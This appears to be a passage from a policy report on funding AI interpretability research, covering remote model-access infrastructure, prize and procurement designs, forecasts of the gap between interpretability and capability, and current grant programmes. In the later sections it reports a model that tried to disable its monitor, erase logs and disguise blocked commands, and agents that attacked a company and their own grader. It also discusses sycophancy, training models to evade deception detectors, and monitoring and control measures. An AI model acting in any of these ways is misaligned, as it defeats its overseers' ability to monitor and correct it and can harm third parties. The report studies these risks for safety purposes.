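Outside researchers can already study the internals of models whose developers have published the weights, but the size of these models is often an obstacle. At the usual precision each weight takes two bytes, so a model with 530 billion weights needs about 1,060 gigabytes of memory just to store them. The powerful chips that many laboratories use hold 80 gigabytes each, so a researcher would need at least 14 of them and the engineering skill to make them work as one machine.

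Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, tried to measure how this affects the field. They identified the largest open model in each of 184 papers from a survey of interpretability research and compared the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns about 25 per cent. Of the papers that had appeared since February 2023, 60.6 per cent still concerned models that scored below 40 per cent, although much stronger open models had become available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think that engineering and infrastructure may explain part of the gap. Some researchers may also have chosen small models because they are easier to understand, and more computing power would not change that choice.

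The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University in Boston, runs large open models on behalf of researchers and lets them look inside. One of its developers' own examples concerns three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. A researcher who wants to know what happens when these neurons are strongly active would proceed as follows:

1. On her own computer, she writes a few lines of code with a free library called NNsight. The code supplies the prompt "The truth is the", sets the three neurons to a high value at the last word, and marks the model's output as a result to save.
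2. NNsight converts the code into an "intervention graph" without running the model. The graph lists each operation in the experiment and the points at which it reads a value from the model's computation or writes one back.
3. Her computer sends the graph to NDIF's server, which can keep the model loaded and ready for use.
4. The server inserts her operations into the model's computation and runs the two together. When a model is spread over many chips, every chip receives the whole graph and applies it to its own share of the weights.
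5. The server sends back only the values she asked to save. In this case they show that the model has inverted its meaning and produced a word such as "lie" instead of "truth".

The graph must follow the order of the model's computation. An experiment cannot use a value from a late layer to change an earlier layer on which that value depends, because each step would need the other's result first. Apart from this limit, researchers can do nearly everything they could do with a model on their own machines, including changing weights and training small additions to the model. They can also test an experiment on a small model locally, then send almost the same code to a large one.

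NDIF is cheap because many people use one loaded copy of a model at the same time, some for only a fraction of a second. On an ordinary research supercomputer, each group reserves its own machines and loads its own copy. In Petals, an older system, volunteers share their chips, but the model's intermediate values have to travel over the internet to the researcher and back whenever she wants to change them. NDIF instead sends the experiment to the model, as a file much smaller than those values.

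The US National Science Foundation supported the project with $9 million, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. Access is free for researchers and teachers with an American affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, and anyone can use the software on their own hardware. An unofficial copy of NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists only 32 chips, eight of them recent and powerful, and more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or its software. Experiments on a finished model take far less computing than training a new one, so 32 chips can serve many more researchers than a comparison with the European plan's 200,000 chips might suggest.

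NDIF has no access to the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. David Bau, who directs it, wants to change that. In March 2025, while the US government was preparing its AI Action Plan, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, sent it three requests:

- Federal agencies should provide lasting funds for interpretability, both for infrastructure such as NDIF and for grants to universities and companies.
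- NIST should set up a working group on technical standards for giving researchers access to a model's computation while protecting its weights.
- The National Science Foundation and the Departments of Energy and Defense should build computing facilities reserved for interpretability research and give priority to work on frontier models.

The standard would let companies apply NDIF's method to their own closed models. Researchers would send experiments to a company's secure system, and the company would keep the weights, monitor use and limit downloads. The download limit could be effective against simple copying. A model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes, so copying it at one gigabyte a day would take more than two years. The limit would be less effective against someone trying to work out the model's design or imitate its answers, which Ho and colleagues also list as risks.

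Bau and colleagues present their case as a matter of American leadership. They say that research on the internals of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had concentrated on China's DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI gave outsiders no access to the internals of its own models. This is good evidence that access influences what scientists study. Their larger claim, that with the right tools "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach", is much harder to accept, because Anthropic's researchers have complete access to Claude and have so far explained only fragments of what it does. Three of the four authors also lead or helped to found NDIF, the company Goodfire or the non-profit laboratory Transluce, all of which could expect to benefit from the spending.

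Shared infrastructure involves almost no central direction. If nobody is testing a promising method on large models, the head of a crash programme can assign a team to do it, while NDIF can only make the test cheap for anyone who wants to run it. But a scientist with an unpopular idea can try it without first persuading a director. Hammond's testbeds for outside scientists would offer the same freedom within a programme that obliged companies to cooperate.

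### Changing what governments fund and buy

Researchers need salaries as well as access to models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a 2025 memo by one of its policy fellows, sets out how the US government could use its ordinary spending powers to get more interpretability research done.

The fellow first proposes that the White House's science council name interpretability a "strategic priority" in the national plan for AI research. The budget office could then tell agencies to follow the plan, and agencies such as DARPA and the National Science Foundation would ask Congress for the money. They could spend it on grants and prizes, and Congress could give tax credits to companies that do such research or use its results. This route is slower than Groves's methods, and Congress could still refuse the money. The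 fellow doesn't propose a sum in the memo.

It next recommends research agreements between agencies, AI companies and interpretability groups. Government experts would attack an AI system that the state wanted to use for important work, much as an enemy might, and interpretability researchers would then try to find and fix the causes of the weaknesses. Such agreements would suit several known problems. For example, researchers can already edit a fact in a model or remove a secret from it, but both operations tend to damage the model's performance elsewhere. A better understanding of how models store information might reduce the damage.

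The last recommendation is that agencies buying AI for high-stakes work should prefer systems that people can understand, and should count a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost. For example, an agency might be offered an opaque system for $10 million and a more interpretable one for $11 million. If it adds $2 million to the price of the opaque system for the risk of hidden faults, the interpretable one is cheaper.

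To arrive at the $2 million, an agency would need to know how much better people understand one system than another, but the memo acknowledges that defining such a ranking is "currently challenging". The fellow hopes that research under the other two recommendations will produce one, and suggests that NIST could begin work on standard measures, even though this may be premature. Yet the memo also presents the procurement preference as an interim measure, for use while more and less interpretable systems exist side by side. An agency that applied it now might reward whichever supplier offered the most convincing explanations, whether or not they were true.

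A government can avoid ranking whole systems if it pays for one result that it knows how to check. A grant pays researchers before they have found anything, while a prize pays only those who have succeeded. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product at a set price if somebody develops one that meets the buyer's specification. Companies therefore know they will have customers if their research succeeds. Ho and colleagues mention that Gavi, an international vaccination partnership, has made such commitments to drug companies to supply poor countries.

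In one possible prize for interpretability, an agency would train 20 models to judge loan applications. Ten would each contain a different hidden rule, such as a preference for applicants who filled in the long form, and the other ten would have no such fault. A team would receive the weights of all 20 models but none of the training data. It would win $50 million if it identified at least nine of the ten faulty models, described their hidden rules correctly and wrongly flagged no more than one sound model, and would otherwise get nothing. A team that tossed a coin for each model would sort them well enough only about once in 8,700 attempts, and would still have to describe the rules.

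Whether a team enters depends on its costs and its chance of winning. If the research costs $10 million, the $50 million prize is worth pursuing only when the team thinks its chance of winning is above 20 per cent. If the teams are evenly matched and only one can win, five teams would break even on average if one of them was certain to succeed, and a sixth would make the contest a losing bet for everyone. A team also needs $10 million up front, which excludes most university groups unless they also have a grant.

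With an advance market commitment, the agency could spend the same $50 million on 100 inspections at $500,000 each, done with any method that passes the test. The inventors would have to turn their method into a service that works on the systems the agency uses, and they would earn the full sum only if they performed all 100 inspections.

Both arrangements depend on a good test. Because the agency planted the faults, the judges can recognise a winner, unlike with Salon's $1 billion prize. But planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. A team might even learn to recognise traces of the extra training that the agency used to plant them. To prevent this, the agency could give the ten sound models similar extra training with a harmless purpose, and use new kinds of fault in each round.

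Payment by results lets the government choose the goal while competing teams choose how to reach it. But the government gives up the ability to change course, because altering the test halfway through would cheat teams that had already spent money trying to pass it. It also gives up the power Groves had to combine partial successes. Two teams competing for $50 million, each with half of a working method, would have good reason to hide their results from each other.

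## Why should interpretability keep pace with capability?

The calls for a larger effort share a claim about timing, namely that AI systems are growing more powerful faster than people are learning how they work. Amodei set out this claim in his April 2025 essay on the urgency of interpretability. Later texts, such as Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* and the memo from the Federation of American Scientists, build on it. The argument has four premises:

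1. Tests of a model's behaviour cannot rule out hidden faults, least of all deceit.
2. A good enough method of studying the model's internal computation could find many of these faults.
3. AI systems may soon be so powerful that it would be unacceptable to use them with such faults undetected.
4. At the present rate of progress, these systems will arrive before the method does.

If all four are true, people must speed up interpretability, slow the growth of capability or accept the danger.

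Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, supports the first premise by citing an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI had tested the update, but the problem became clear only when users complained. Some of OpenAI's testers had noticed before the release that the model felt "off", which weakens the example, but Goodfire argues that better tools would have let them trace this impression to a specific change inside the model.

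The second premise rests partly on an experiment at Anthropic. One team deliberately trained a fault into a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to find out what was wrong. Several succeeded, and Amodei reports that some of them made good use of interpretability tools, though he doesn't claim that those teams would have failed without them.

Amodei hopes this work will lead to a "brain scan" that is highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including deceit and power-seeking. Such a scan would have to remain independent of training. Suppose developers train a model until a deception detector stops flagging it. The model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may now deceive them in a way the detector misses, and the detector can't show which. Amodei therefore advises developers to treat the scan like an exam whose questions the model has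 never seen, hardly ever training on its results and not consulting it too often while they are still adjusting the model.

The third premise is precautionary. In 2025 Amodei acknowledged that nobody had solid evidence of dangerous deceit arising without artificial encouragement, and he thought interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. He also didn't think researchers had to understand everything. Each advance makes a good outcome more likely, and researchers don't need to explain every calculation in a loan model to discover that it favours people who filled in the long form.

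Amodei has a commercial interest in his conclusion. He writes that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" with customers who need explanations for decisions, and that competitors who don't like this should invest in interpretability too. His interest doesn't make the premises false, but it is a reason to look closely at the remedies, all of which would let Anthropic keep building stronger models.

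Amodei proposed voluntary research, disclosure rules and controls on exports of advanced chips to China, but no crash programme. He opposed requiring companies to scan their models because the science was too young to make clear what a law should require. Anthropic has since called for binding audits of frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

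### How large is the gap?

The fourth premise depends on two forecasts by Amodei. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability will be a reliable way to diagnose problems, even in very advanced AI, within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts are right and the systems do arrive that early, they will exist for three to nine years before interpretability can reliably diagnose their problems.

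The Federation of American Scientists memo also describes such a gap and says that "AI companies" expect to need five to ten years. Its source is Amodei's essay, so this is one man's estimate, and he doesn't explain how he reached it. Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 is much more ambitious than this forecast, unless it applies to simpler systems than the ones he fears.

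The two forecasts give a rough idea of how much a crash programme would have to speed up research. April 2025 to the end of 2027 is about 2.7 years. To fit five years of research into that time, the field would have to work 1.9 times as fast as Amodei expected. To fit in ten years, it would have to work 3.7 times as fast. The table repeats the calculation for other deadlines.

| Method needed by the end of | Years from April 2025 | Speed-up needed if the research would take 5 years | Speed-up needed if it would take 10 years |
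|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.7 | 2.9 times | 5.9 times |
| 2027 | 2.7 | 1.9 times | 3.7 times |
| 2028 | 3.7 | 1.4 times | 2.7 times |
| 2029 | 4.7 | 1.1 times | 2.1 times |

These figures apply if the faster work began in April 2025. If research instead continued at the expected rate until October 2026, three and a half to eight and a half years of work at that rate remained, with 15 months left until the end of 2027. The field would then have to work roughly three to seven times as fast to finish in time.

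Amodei hoped that export controls would provide some of the missing time. If they gave the United States and its allies a one- or two-year lead over China, American companies could use part of it to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Even a two-year delay would not close a three-year gap, but it would move the deadline from 2027 to 2029 and reduce the speed-up needed from between two and four times to between one and two. A large research programme might plausibly double the speed of a science, but quadrupling it is much more ambitious.

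The United States can use this lead only if its companies slow down together, because no single company is far enough ahead of the others to slow down alone. In the pseudonymous forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects that Anthropic would have less than a month of lead to use for safety research. In 2025 Amodei was "quite skeptical" that companies could slow down together, even within the democratic countries, given how much money AI was worth.

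### Why companies would do too little

The economic argument for public money does not depend on these dates. Safety research is a public good, as Ho and colleagues point out, so companies will tend to underfund it. They also don't bear the full cost of their failures. Suppose a hidden fault has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and the company responsible is worth $20 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $200 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than $200 million on preventing the fault, although prevention would be worth up to $1 billion to society.

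Competition makes this worse. The Stanford economist Charles Jones describes the AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each company reasons that the others will race whatever it does, and that it may be safer than they are, so it should race too (Gilson, 2026).

But developers can also profit from interpretability. Amodei points out that lenders cannot use opaque models for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation, so a developer who could supply explanations would gain customers. Goodfire's business depends on similar demand. Companies will therefore probably pay for tools that repair their own products or explain decisions to customers. They have much less reason to pay for methods that let outsiders check their claims, or for research that would most likely delay their own next release.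 The US government's plan for AI research is supposed to favour such work. The Federation of American Scientists describes the plan's priorities as research that industry is unlikely to fund because it lacks quick returns.

### How much would be worth spending?

The simplest way to keep safety research in step with capability is to give it a fixed share of AI research budgets. In 2023 and 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other prominent scientists called for a share of one third. A company that spent $9 billion on AI research would then spend $3 billion of it on safety, and if it doubled its research budget, it would have to double its safety budget too. The share covers all safety and ethics research, however, so interpretability might receive only a small part of the money.

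*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) tries to calculate the right amount from the size of the danger. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that value, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones compares this with the covid pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

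In his model, a society divides its income between consumption and reducing AI risk for a number of years, normally ten. At the end of that period, AI either kills everyone or is no longer a threat. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here δ is the remaining risk, and η measures how effectively spending reduces it. If η is 0.2, spending 1 per cent more lowers the risk by 0.2 per cent of its current level. The last factor, v, is the value of a person's remaining life divided by what that person consumes while the spending lasts.

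Jones's standard case assumes a risk of 1 per cent, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, reducing the total risk to 0.75 per cent. The case gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent. The optimal share falls to 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9 per cent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk.

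Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent, or more than $310 billion a year for the United States, in 65 per cent of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson he couldn't give an exact figure but the right one was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

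These recommendations are hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. GDP per person is about $85,000, so 15.8 per cent of it for ten years comes to about $134,000. That spending would reduce each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point. Jones values a person's remaining life at the end of the decade at about $7.5 million, so the reduction is worth about $25,000, less than a fifth of its cost.

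The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in v. A life worth $10 million equals about 180 years, or 18 decades, of an average American's consumption. The model spreads the spending over a decade but uses 180 instead of 18, which makes life look ten times too valuable. With matching units, the best amount to spend in the standard case would be nothing, and justifying the 15.8 per cent would take an initial risk of about 10 per cent. The random runs appear to have the same flaw. A 10 per cent risk is not outlandish, since Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answers were 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. But the claim that even a 1 per cent risk justifies such large sums does not hold on the model's assumptions.

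A crash programme would cost far less than anything in Jones's model, so it would need to achieve far less to justify the expense. If it cost as much as the Manhattan Project, which Hammond puts at $24 billion in today's money, each of roughly 340 million Americans would pay about $71. With a life valued at $10 million, that is worth paying if the programme lowers the chance of everyone dying by one in 140,000. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without any special concern for distant generations, supports much more government spending against catastrophes. One in 140,000 is a very low threshold for a programme that reduces the danger at all, but a programme that increased the danger by that amount would not be worth running even if it were free.

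### Would more research close the gap?

Money pays for researchers and computers, but nobody knows how much understanding they would produce. Jones assumes a range of values for how effective spending is, from useless to almost perfect. The one-third rule would keep the two budgets in proportion, but not understanding and capability, because methods may not carry over to new models. Goodfire is optimistic, partly because researchers can measure and alter every part of a model, which biologists cannot do with a living brain, and partly because AI agents can take over some of the tedious work. It also says that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour can be explained.

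Interpretability might also speed up capability by helping companies build stronger models. Goodfire advertises this as a benefit, and expects that a closer view of how training changes a model will lead to better training methods and more efficient models. Suppose a programme delivered a reliable scan two years early, but its discoveries also brought the most powerful systems forward by six months. The gap between capability and interpretability would shrink by a year and a half instead of two years. If the discoveries brought those systems forward by more than two years, the programme would widen the gap.

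The risk is greatest when researchers use interpretability to shape a model during training, as Goodfire wants to do with what it calls "intentional design". This also conflicts with Amodei's advice to keep the scan independent, because a developer who steers training with internal measurements cannot then treat the same measurements as an impartial check. A public programme could reduce both problems by giving priority to detecting faults in finished models, which helps competitors less than a better training method does.

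A more basic doubt is whether interpretability deserves priority over other safety methods. The Federation of American Scientists says a safety strategy also needs thorough tests of behaviour and "control measures", which limit the harm a model can do even if it has bad aims. For example, another program could watch the model's actions and block dangerous ones. These methods don't require understanding the model's computation. If they work well enough, people could use powerful systems safely for some years while interpretability caught up.

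An experiment that Anthropic published in September 2026 shows what such methods can and cannot do. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks known to be open to cheating, then gave it a hard mathematical proof to write while a monitor checked for a particular cheat. When the model couldn't solve the problem honestly, it tried to shut down the monitor and erase the log. When a second safeguard blocked those commands, it disguised them and tried again. It tried to get around its restrictions in 38 per cent of sessions with one set of instructions and in 86 per cent with a more aggressive set. The model it had been trained from did so in 0 and 2 per cent of sessions respectively.

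Anthropic had encouraged this fault, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary models behave this way. They do show that researchers can observe serious misbehaviour without looking inside a model. They also show why control measures may not be enough, because a capable model whose aim is to cheat will look for weaknesses in whatever monitors it. A scan of its internal computation might reveal that aim before the model found a weakness.

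### Slowing capability

The gap between interpretability and capability also narrows if powerful systems arrive later. In 2025 Amodei compared slowing development against market pressure to trying to "stop a freight train with your toe", but thought it just barely possible if compelling evidence of danger appeared. By the summer of 2026, many people in the industry wanted at least the option to slow down.

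On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capability could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. According to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026), they also acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone.

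Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Its signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its DeepMind division. He also quotes a signatory from Google DeepMind who restates Amodei's first premise, that developers can test whether an AI system behaves well but not yet whether it will keep doing so "when it matters". The letter mentions time to address risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but not interpretability. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that security and oversight would be futile against machines that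 can rapidly improve themselves.

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for an actual slowdown, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been helping to build its own successors since about that summer and had advanced much faster as a result. The second was that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to, and had tried to break into the program that was grading them. He feared that a more capable swarm with similar aims might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. The year before, he had expected evidence of danger to come from inside the models, but this evidence came from the agents' behaviour.

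His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same access as its own employees, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He stresses that companies would keep training models but would take enough time over each one to make it safe.

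Amodei believes that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to advance alignment. In 2025 he had hoped to gain the same amount of time from a national lead. Either way, a 2027 deadline would move to 2028 or 2029. A research programme would still be needed after a slowdown, because on his earlier forecast interpretability would not be ready before 2030, but its task would be much easier. Research at up to twice the expected speed could be enough, where four times might otherwise be needed.

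He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could not deceive people or act independently to any significant extent, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study. This argument supports spending heavily on research during a slowdown, but it also weakens the case for having started a crash programme in 2023, when Hammond and others first asked for one. That case still has some force, because some methods that researchers developed on weaker models, such as the search for patterns of internal activity, carried over to stronger ones.

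Interpretability is less prominent in this plan than in the 2025 essay. According to Ball, it is one of four areas that Amodei thinks would benefit from extra time, along with alignment, testing and "operational excellence", which includes secure test environments and better monitoring. In his later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) likewise writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on how well developers can look inside a model, but also on how carefully they train it and whether they will hold it back. He proposes a law with five elements, including "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves, but still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

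His advice has become harder to separate from his commercial position. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft for a public share offering. A slowdown that bound every company would also protect whichever one was ahead when it began. But the heads of three competitors, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, expressed support.

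Governments reacted less warmly. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The White House did adopt something like the plan's first step that September, in an accord with the leading companies. The second step is harder because competitors who agree to limit their own progress may be breaking competition law. The plan therefore needs a waiver from the US government, which has refused to slow down.

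## What programmes exist now, and how does their funding compare with spending on capability?

Governments, foundations and AI companies already pay for research on AI safety. They mostly give grants to separate teams, without the central direction that Hammond wanted, and interpretability is only one of many subjects they support. Announcements and news reports may use "funding" for a promise in a government budget, a foundation's commitment over several years or a grant to a research team, although only the grant is already paying researchers.

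### The Alignment Project

The British government founded the UK AI Security Institute in 2023 to study and test advanced AI. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside alignment researchers. The fund began with just over £15 million from a coalition that included Amazon, Anthropic, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies in Britain and Canada. OpenAI, Microsoft and four other partners joined in February 2026 and brought the total to £27 million.

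The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute asked 101 of the applicants for full proposals, helped them improve their plans and budgets, and chose 60. If these projects shared the whole £27 million, they received £450,000 each on average. That would pay three researchers £75,000 a year for two years, with nothing left for computing. The fund therefore also offers computing time, and Amazon promised credits worth up to £5 million at the launch, according to the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. Four Canadian projects receive much less than the average, at $165,000 each for one year, which CIFAR may extend for a second.

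Interpretability is one of about ten fields that the fund supports. The others include cognitive science, economics, cryptography and the monitoring of AI systems. An equal split would give interpretability £2.7 million, though its real share could be larger or smaller. The institute picked out three projects to show the range:

- LawZero, a non-profit organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language, so that people can follow the reasoning.
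- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives to AI. One of their questions is how a system's behaviour changes when its designers decide what it should remember or forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. Ordinary training can settle on any of several solutions, like the two rules for judging loans, and developers can't easily predict which. If they knew the odds, they might be able to steer training towards the solution they want.

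All three projects could make AI systems more trustworthy, but none aims to explain what an existing model computes. Counting the whole £27 million as interpretability funding would greatly overstate how much goes to that work.

The number of applications shows that many researchers would like to work on alignment, but not that the institute could have spent billions. Funding the 41 shortlisted projects it turned down would have cost about £18 million more at the average grant. But the applicants knew they could ask for at most £1 million, so they had no reason to propose the large projects a crash programme would need.

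In February 2026 the AI Security Institute promised to open applications for another round of *The Alignment Project* in the summer. By August it had announced on the project's website that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. This uncertainty makes it hard for a university group to hire people for longer than its current grant lasts.

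The fund also depends partly on the companies whose products it hopes to make safer. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI states that its money does not influence which projects are selected and only lets the institute fund more proposals that experts have already reviewed. It says it supports outside researchers because nobody knows which approach will work, and independent teams can test ideas that don't fit any company's plans. This is a reasonable argument for funding a diverse range of research, but companies remain free to stop paying if outside research becomes inconvenient.

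### Other British programmes

The institute itself will get much more money than it has given away. In October 2026 the British government promised it an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Its present budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million a year that its American counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That implies about $80 million, or £60 million, a year. The new money would raise the institute's budget by two thirds if spread over three years, or by 40 per cent if spread over five.

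Most of the package that contained this promise was for other purposes. The package totalled about £600 million ($800 million), according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The government set aside £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber defence projects. The Budget also contained £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* notes. These measures could prevent a great deal of harm from attacks and accidents, but they don't explain why a model behaves as it does.

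The AI Security Institute does not claim to have closed that gap. It wrote in a letter that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited the letter in November 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Some of the institute's grants also focus more on society's defences than on the models. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 for research on protecting systems such as financial markets, healthcare and transport.

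The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky research, started a second British programme for trustworthy AI, Safeguarded AI, in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets an exact requirement, and on how to fit such systems into society.

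Suppose an AI system proposes a plan for running an electricity grid. A separate checker could accept the plan only if it came with a proof that no power line would carry more than its safe load. The grid's operators would not need to understand how the AI system found the plan, but they would need an accurate mathematical description of the grid, because the proof would apply to the description and not to the real power lines. This approach could provide good evidence of safety without interpretability for tasks that engineers can describe so precisely, but nobody has a comparable description of everything that could go wrong when an AI agent runs a business.

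### What followed the American plan

Bau and colleagues asked the US government for lasting funds for interpretability while it was drafting its AI Action Plan. The plan, which the White House published in July 2025, included part of what they requested. It acknowledged that people understand the inner workings of frontier AI systems poorly. It recommended that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability, methods of controlling AI systems and their resistance to attack, with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation taking part. It also recommended that the next national plan for AI research give these subjects priority. The Action Plan did not say how much money any of this work should receive.

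The National Science Foundation was already giving $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers experiment on large open models. The administration's biggest announcements since then have been about using AI in other sciences. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Genesis Mission's $5 billion covers 278 projects. That averages $18 million per project, 30 times the average grant from the Alignment Project. The government can evidently fund science with AI at this scale, but total federal research funding will probably fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). A new interpretability programme might so have to take money from existing research.

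The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models for safety and capability. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its funding is still only about $10 million a year. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill becomes law, Congress would have to provide the money in separate legislation.

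Meanwhile, the centre has struggled to do its existing job. It had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. One director lost the post within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information, a technology news site. A White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. The move might make the centre more influential, but a few officials near the president cannot do the work of a laboratory with a large scientific staff.

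Private donors have started to support government testing of AI. The charity Founders Pledge made five grants in the first half of 2026, partly to help governments test for the right risks and compare the results. It argues that the British, American and European testing bodies depend on outside experts even for basic duties. If so, these bodies would have to grow considerably before they could manage a research programme costing billions.

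### Foundations and company grants

Foundations support a wider range of independent teams. Schmidt Sciences (2025), founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, had awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects through its AI Safety Science programme by July 2025, an average of around $370,000 each. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for technical safety research in February 2025. It expected to spend about $40 million on them and said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. Coefficient Giving names no total budget for its more recent Project Tailwind.

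FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI, obtained more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 from donors including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and a fund supported by an industry association. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the organisation announced plans to increase its research staff from 15 to more than 30 within a year, set up a group for technical questions of governance, offer fellowships to at least 20 people a year and hold more workshops. The $30 million thus pays for training and events as well as research, and interpretability is only one of the subjects FAR.AI has studied.

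Companies sometimes give computing time instead of cash. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service. They can use the credits to study the safety of models with public weights, for example how training on one narrow task can cause bad behaviour elsewhere. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) lists the mechanisms behind such changes among the open questions. But a university cannot pay a student with credits, and providing them may cost the company less than their face value.

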